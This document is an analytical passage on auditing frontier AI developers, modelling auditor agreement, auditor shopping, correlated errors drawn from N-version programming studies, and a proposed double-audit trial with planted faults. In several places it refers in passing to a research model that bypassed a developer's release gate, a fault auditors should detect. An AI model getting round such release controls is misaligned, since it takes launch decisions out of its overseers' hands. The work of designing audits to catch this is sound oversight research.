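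AI companies have made their own proposals. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the US should regulate AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with compulsory testing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The Decoder reports that Anthropic proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that companies could not pick the most lenient one. In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their labs with access like an employee's, though Kalkar and colleagues report disputes over what those evaluators may publish.

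Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. Evaluators who work in a lab every day are more likely to hear about the research model than an auditor who visits once a year, but they may also come to share the lab staff's view of it. Because so much would depend on their judgment, a rating system would need some measure of its quality. Agreement between evaluators on shared cases would be one of the easiest to collect.

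The Illinois law requires developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and to keep the full version for as long as the model is in use plus five years. If a developer changes auditors, outsiders will be able to compare the published reports. An overseer with access to the full versions could also ask a second auditor whether the recorded findings support the verdict.

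## How much agreement a safety decision needs

A board, insurer or regulator that relies on an audit needs to know how likely it is that the developer has a serious weakness the auditor missed. Whether another auditor would have agreed matters only as far as it changes that probability. A simple model can illustrate the size of that change, using assumed error rates because nobody has measured them for AI governance audits.

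Suppose one developer in five has a serious weakness, such as a release gate that can't stop a launch. An auditor catches the weakness 70% of the time and wrongly fails a sound developer 10% of the time. If two such auditors each judged 1,000 developers and made their errors independently, we would expect these results:

| | Weak developers | Sound developers | Share that are weak |
|---|---|---|---|
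| **Both auditors pass** | 18 | 648 | 2.7% |
| **They disagree** | 84 | 144 | 37% |
| **Both auditors fail** | 98 | 8 | 92% |

The auditors agree on 77% of developers, which gives a kappa of 0.34. One auditor would pass 60 weak developers and 720 sound ones, so a developer that passes one audit has a 7.7% chance of being weak. A pass from a second, independent auditor reduces that chance to 2.7%. But if the second auditor repeats all of the first one's errors, the chance stays at 7.7%, even though the two agree perfectly.

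The auditors agree on 82% of the sound developers but only 58% of the weak ones, a difference that matters for safety and that the overall 77% doesn't show.

### When the developer chooses

If a weak developer can consult three such auditors and hire the most lenient, as in the earlier example of auditor shopping, its chance of passing rises from 30% to 66%. Almost every sound developer passes too. A developer that passes then has a 14% chance of being weak, not much lower than the 20% chance before any audit.

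Disagreement does more harm here because the developer can exploit it. In this example, each of the three auditors has a 30% chance of passing a weak developer. If a regulator assigns one at random, the developer's chance of passing is 30% however often the auditors disagree. If the developer can pick any auditor who would pass it, its chance is still 30% when all three always reach the same verdict, but 48% when they share a verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise.

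A developer may not even need to approach all three auditors. Suppose they pass weak developers 10%, 30% and 50% of the time. With random assignment, a weak developer still has a 30% chance of passing on average, but one that knows the auditors' reputations can choose the most lenient and raise its chance to 50%.

A regulator that sees every auditor's verdict wants auditors whose errors differ. When it sees only the verdict the developer selected, those differences help the developer, who can choose the most favorable one.

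The EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem. The European Commission's *Annex VII*, which gives the text before the July 2026 amendments, lets a company choose its notified body but requires it to declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another. This should prevent a company from applying to several bodies and keeping the best result, but it can still choose a body known to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to discourage shopping among AI auditors. Such terms could require auditors to tell the regulator about any audit that a developer ends early.

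Comparing auditors can also reveal whether they are lenient for commercial reasons. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. There is no obvious reason for honest differences in judgment to follow that pattern.

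### Why separate checks fail together

The 2.7% figure depends on the assumption that two auditors who work separately make their mistakes independently. Software engineers once made a similar assumption about N-version programming, in which several people separately write versions of the same program and a computer accepts the answer that most versions give.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Each of 27 students at two universities wrote a program to decide whether radar readings showed a threat that called for an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 test cases before they ran it on a million more.

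Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent on paper but not on a computer that rounds its results. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after problems in an earlier experiment. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest.

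Some supporters of the method later argued that a better development process could make failures independent. Using more varied programmers has not been enough, at least when the programmers are AI models. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using different tools, models and programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs used the wrong circle to check whether three points fitted within a given radius. In two other parts of the task, the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle.

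Auditors can fail together in the same way without sharing an employer or talking to each other, because some weaknesses are harder to find. Suppose half of the weak developers have an obvious problem, such as missing signatures, which each auditor misses 10% of the time. The other half have an executive who is not really free to refuse a launch, which each auditor misses 50% of the time. The average is still 30%, but the chance that both auditors miss a weakness rises from 9% to 13%:

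(0.1² + 0.5²) / 2 = 0.13

After two passes, the chance of a weakness is then 3.9% instead of 2.7%. Nearly all the remaining weak developers have the second problem, which is probably the more dangerous one.

A second check can still help. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. Voting was very good at removing mistakes that only one program made, but not those that two of the three shared. A second audit should likewise protect well against one careless auditor, but less well against a problem that most auditors find hard to see.

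Knight and Leveson doubted that chance alone would produce enough diversity, and pointed out that hardware engineers deliberately look for failures that several components might share. A regulator could ask one audit team to start with policies and executives, and the other to start with system logs and engineers. The second team would be more likely to find out about the research model that bypassed the release gate.

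### When agreement misleads

Some engineers proposed testing critical software cheaply by running two versions and assuming the output is correct whenever they agree. Knight and Leveson noted that two earlier experiments had done this and so might have missed errors common to both versions. Studies that only compare auditors with each other could also miss errors that the auditors share.

*Who Audits Whom* uses a standard formula for the chance that two reviewers both miss a fault. If each misses it with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

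P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.3, the chance that both auditors miss a weak developer is 9% if their misses are independent and 19.5% if the correlation between them is 0.5. The second row below applies the same correlation to wrongful fails. The last row describes more accurate auditors, who catch 90% of weak developers and wrongly fail 5% of sound ones.

| Pair of auditors | Agreement | Kappa | Chance of weakness after one pass | After two passes |
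|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original pair, independent errors** | 77% | 0.34 | 7.7% | 2.7% |
| **Original pair, correlation of 0.5** | 89% | 0.67 | 7.7% | 5.4% |
| **Original pair, identical errors** | 100% | 1 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| **More accurate pair, independent errors** | 89% | 0.67 | 2.6% | 0.3% |

The pair with correlated errors and the more accurate pair have the same agreement, the same kappa and the same pass rate, 78%. But a developer that passes both audits is about 20 times as likely to be weak with the first pair as with the second. A regulator can't tell from the verdicts alone which pair it has, so it needs some cases with known answers.

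Unanimous agreement can become less convincing as more people agree. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculate how much eyewitness identifications should increase confidence that a suspect is guilty. They assume a 1% chance that the police ran the line-up in a way that leads nearly every witness to pick the suspect. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can then raise the probability of guilt to 95%. The paper connects this result with an ancient Jewish rule under which a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges found him guilty.

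The same can happen with audits. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a developer has prepared its files and staff so well that every auditor will pass it. With the original auditors, the chance of a weakness falls to about 2.1% after five passes, compared with 0.1% without such preparation. After ten passes it rises again to 3.2%. Even a sound developer would normally have about a 65% chance of at least one wrongful fail in ten audits, so a perfect record suggests that the auditors may all have seen the same staged evidence. Few developers will ever have ten audits, but extra passes stop adding much assurance well before the tenth.

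Disagreement can therefore be worth publishing. In the model, a developer with a split verdict has a 37% chance of being weak, almost twice the original 20%. If the two teams settle their differences before publishing a joint pass, readers lose that warning. Duflo and colleagues cite a real example from credit ratings. Griffin and Tang studied a single rating agency, where an internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team closer to the business. The gap in accuracy predicted later downgrades.

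A useful report would give each team's original verdict, the requirement they disagreed on and the reason. A regulator could then see whether to clarify the criterion, because one team accepted the message thread as approval and the other did not, or to investigate the company, because only one team found the research model. Some details would have to stay confidential, for example if the disagreement was about an unfixed security flaw.

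### What different decisions require

How reliable an audit must be depends on what a mistake would cost. In the model, the evidence leaves the following number of sound developers for every weak one:

| Evidence about the developer | Sound developers per weak one |
|---|---|
| **No audit** | 4 |
| **A pass from the most lenient of three auditors** | 6 |
| **One pass from an assigned auditor** | 12 |
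| **Two independent passes from assigned auditors** | 36 |

On these numbers, relying on one pass from an assigned auditor makes sense only if the harm from approving a weak developer is less than 12 times the benefit of approving a sound one. With two independent passes, the limit is 36 times.

A developer that only wants advice needs very little agreement between its auditors. Two independent auditors will catch at least 91% of weak developers between them, compared with 70% for two auditors who always agree. At least one of the independent auditors will also raise a false alarm at 19% of sound developers, but staff can check the finding and dismiss it.

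Insurers need error rates that are known and stable. Suppose a weak developer costs its insurer an average of $10 million a year in claims and a sound one costs nothing. The expected cost of insuring a developer that passed its audit is about $770,000 a year if the insurer assigned the auditor, but $1.4 million if the developer picked the most lenient of three auditors. An insurer with many clients could tolerate random disagreement between auditors because these averages already include it, but auditor shopping would make its premiums too low.

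Shared errors are a problem for insurers too, because one weakness that every auditor misses could lead to claims from several developers at once. Insurers would have only a few frontier developers to cover, so those losses would not average out. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is better suited to risks from using AI systems than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

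Release decisions are the most demanding because one unsafe launch could do irreversible harm, even if most launches are safe. Suppose that harm would be 1,000 times the benefit of approving a sound developer. Each independent pass from the original auditors triples the ratio of sound to weak developers, so justifying approval would take six passes, and only 53% of sound developers would get all six. Three passes from the more accurate auditors would also be enough, and 86% of sound developers would get them. Improving the auditors is therefore better than adding more of them.

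Low agreement can show that auditors are not accurate enough, because their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. If a regulator can accept wrong verdicts in at most 2% of cases, its auditors must agree at least 96% of the time.

Regulators also need a rule for split verdicts. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two control programs disagreed. A regulator could similarly hold a release until someone resolves the disputed finding. A third auditor's pass should not be enough to clear the release, because in the model a developer with two passes and one fail still has a 16% chance of being weak. This rule reduces the share of weak developers that get through from 30% to 9%, but it also raises the share of sound developers that are delayed from 10% to 19%.

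Brundage and colleagues propose using several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies for their highest assurance level. They consider lower levels appropriate where audit errors would do less damage.

### A double-audit trial

Nobody can yet put real numbers into this model for AI governance. The most direct way to get them would be a trial in which two teams separately audit the same developers. The trial would build on the proposal to repeat some audits as a quality check, but the organisers would plan both audits from the start.

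The teams should come from different organisations and work without knowing each other's identity or findings. Each would send its verdicts to a coordinator before any contact with the other team. To avoid giving either team a private hint, the coordinator could handle questions about the audit criteria as Knight and Leveson handled their students' questions. They replied by email and sent the answer to everyone if it revealed a general flaw in the specification. If a team discovered an urgent danger, it would have to tell the developer at once, and the coordinator would record how this affected the other audit.

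Both teams would need the same contract, budget, time and rights of access, and the coordinator should log every request the developer refuses. The developer should preserve its records as of an agreed date. The organisers could randomise which team goes first at each developer, because executives will be better prepared for the second team's interviews.

Before the audits begin, the organisers should publish the requirements, the severity grades, the rule for an overall pass and the main measure of agreement. Otherwise they could see the results and then choose whichever measure looked best. The teams should still be free to choose which records to read and whom to interview, since the trial is partly testing those choices.

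The measure should also reflect how serious each disagreement is. Suppose two teams grade 40 requirements as met, minor failure or major failure. Each requirement could score 0 if the teams give the same grade, 1 if their grades are neighbouring, and 4 if one team says "met" and the other "major failure". If eight requirements are one grade apart, the total is 8. If six are one grade apart and two are at opposite ends, it is 14. The teams agree on 80% of the requirements in both cases, but their disagreements are more serious in the second. The weights are a matter of judgment, so the organisers should fix them beforehand and publish the full table of grades.

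Auditors who never visited the company could then judge both teams' evidence files. If they reached the same verdict on both, the original teams probably read the criteria differently. If they reached a different verdict on each file, the teams had probably collected different evidence.

To measure accuracy as well as agreement, the trial would need planted faults. The organisers might remove an approval from a copy of an old release file, or edit a list of internal systems to include a model that bypassed the gate. They should also include records that look suspicious but meet the requirements. *Who Audits Whom* recommends reporting detection rates together with false alarms, because an auditor can catch every fault by flagging everything.

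Planted faults would also expose errors that teams share. If two teams each missed 6 of 20 faults independently, they would miss about two of the same ones on average. If they missed five of the same ones, they would have a common blind spot. But the organisers can only plant faults they have thought of, and a real company can't easily fake a chief executive's pressure on her staff. Including that kind of fault would require a simulated company, with actors or briefed volunteers in the main roles.

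For real faults, the overlap between the teams' findings gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. If one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and six appear in both sets, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. Ecologists count animals in a similar way. If both teams tend to miss the same faults, the true total is higher.

The small number of frontier developers is the hardest problem. Under the model, only two or three of 12 developers would have a serious weakness. If the true kappa were 0.34, the 95% confidence interval around an estimate of it would run from below zero to about 1. Estimating a 70% detection rate to within ten percentage points would take about 80 developers with a serious weakness, or about 400 developers in all.

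Planting ten faults at each of the 12 developers would give 120 tests of each team's work. A team that reads one company's files carelessly will probably miss several faults there, so the tests would not be fully independent. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results at the same company, the 120 faults would give about as much information as 63 independent ones. A detection rate of 70% would then have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify poor auditing, but not to show that auditors miss only one serious fault in a hundred.

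A simulated company avoids part of this limit because many teams can audit it. If 14 of 20 teams caught a fault, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would be about 48% to 85%, and the organisers could see which faults most teams missed. They could then correct the criteria that caused confusion before running double audits at a few real developers. Auditing all 12 developers twice would cost about $24 million at $1 million per audit, $12 million more than auditing each once.
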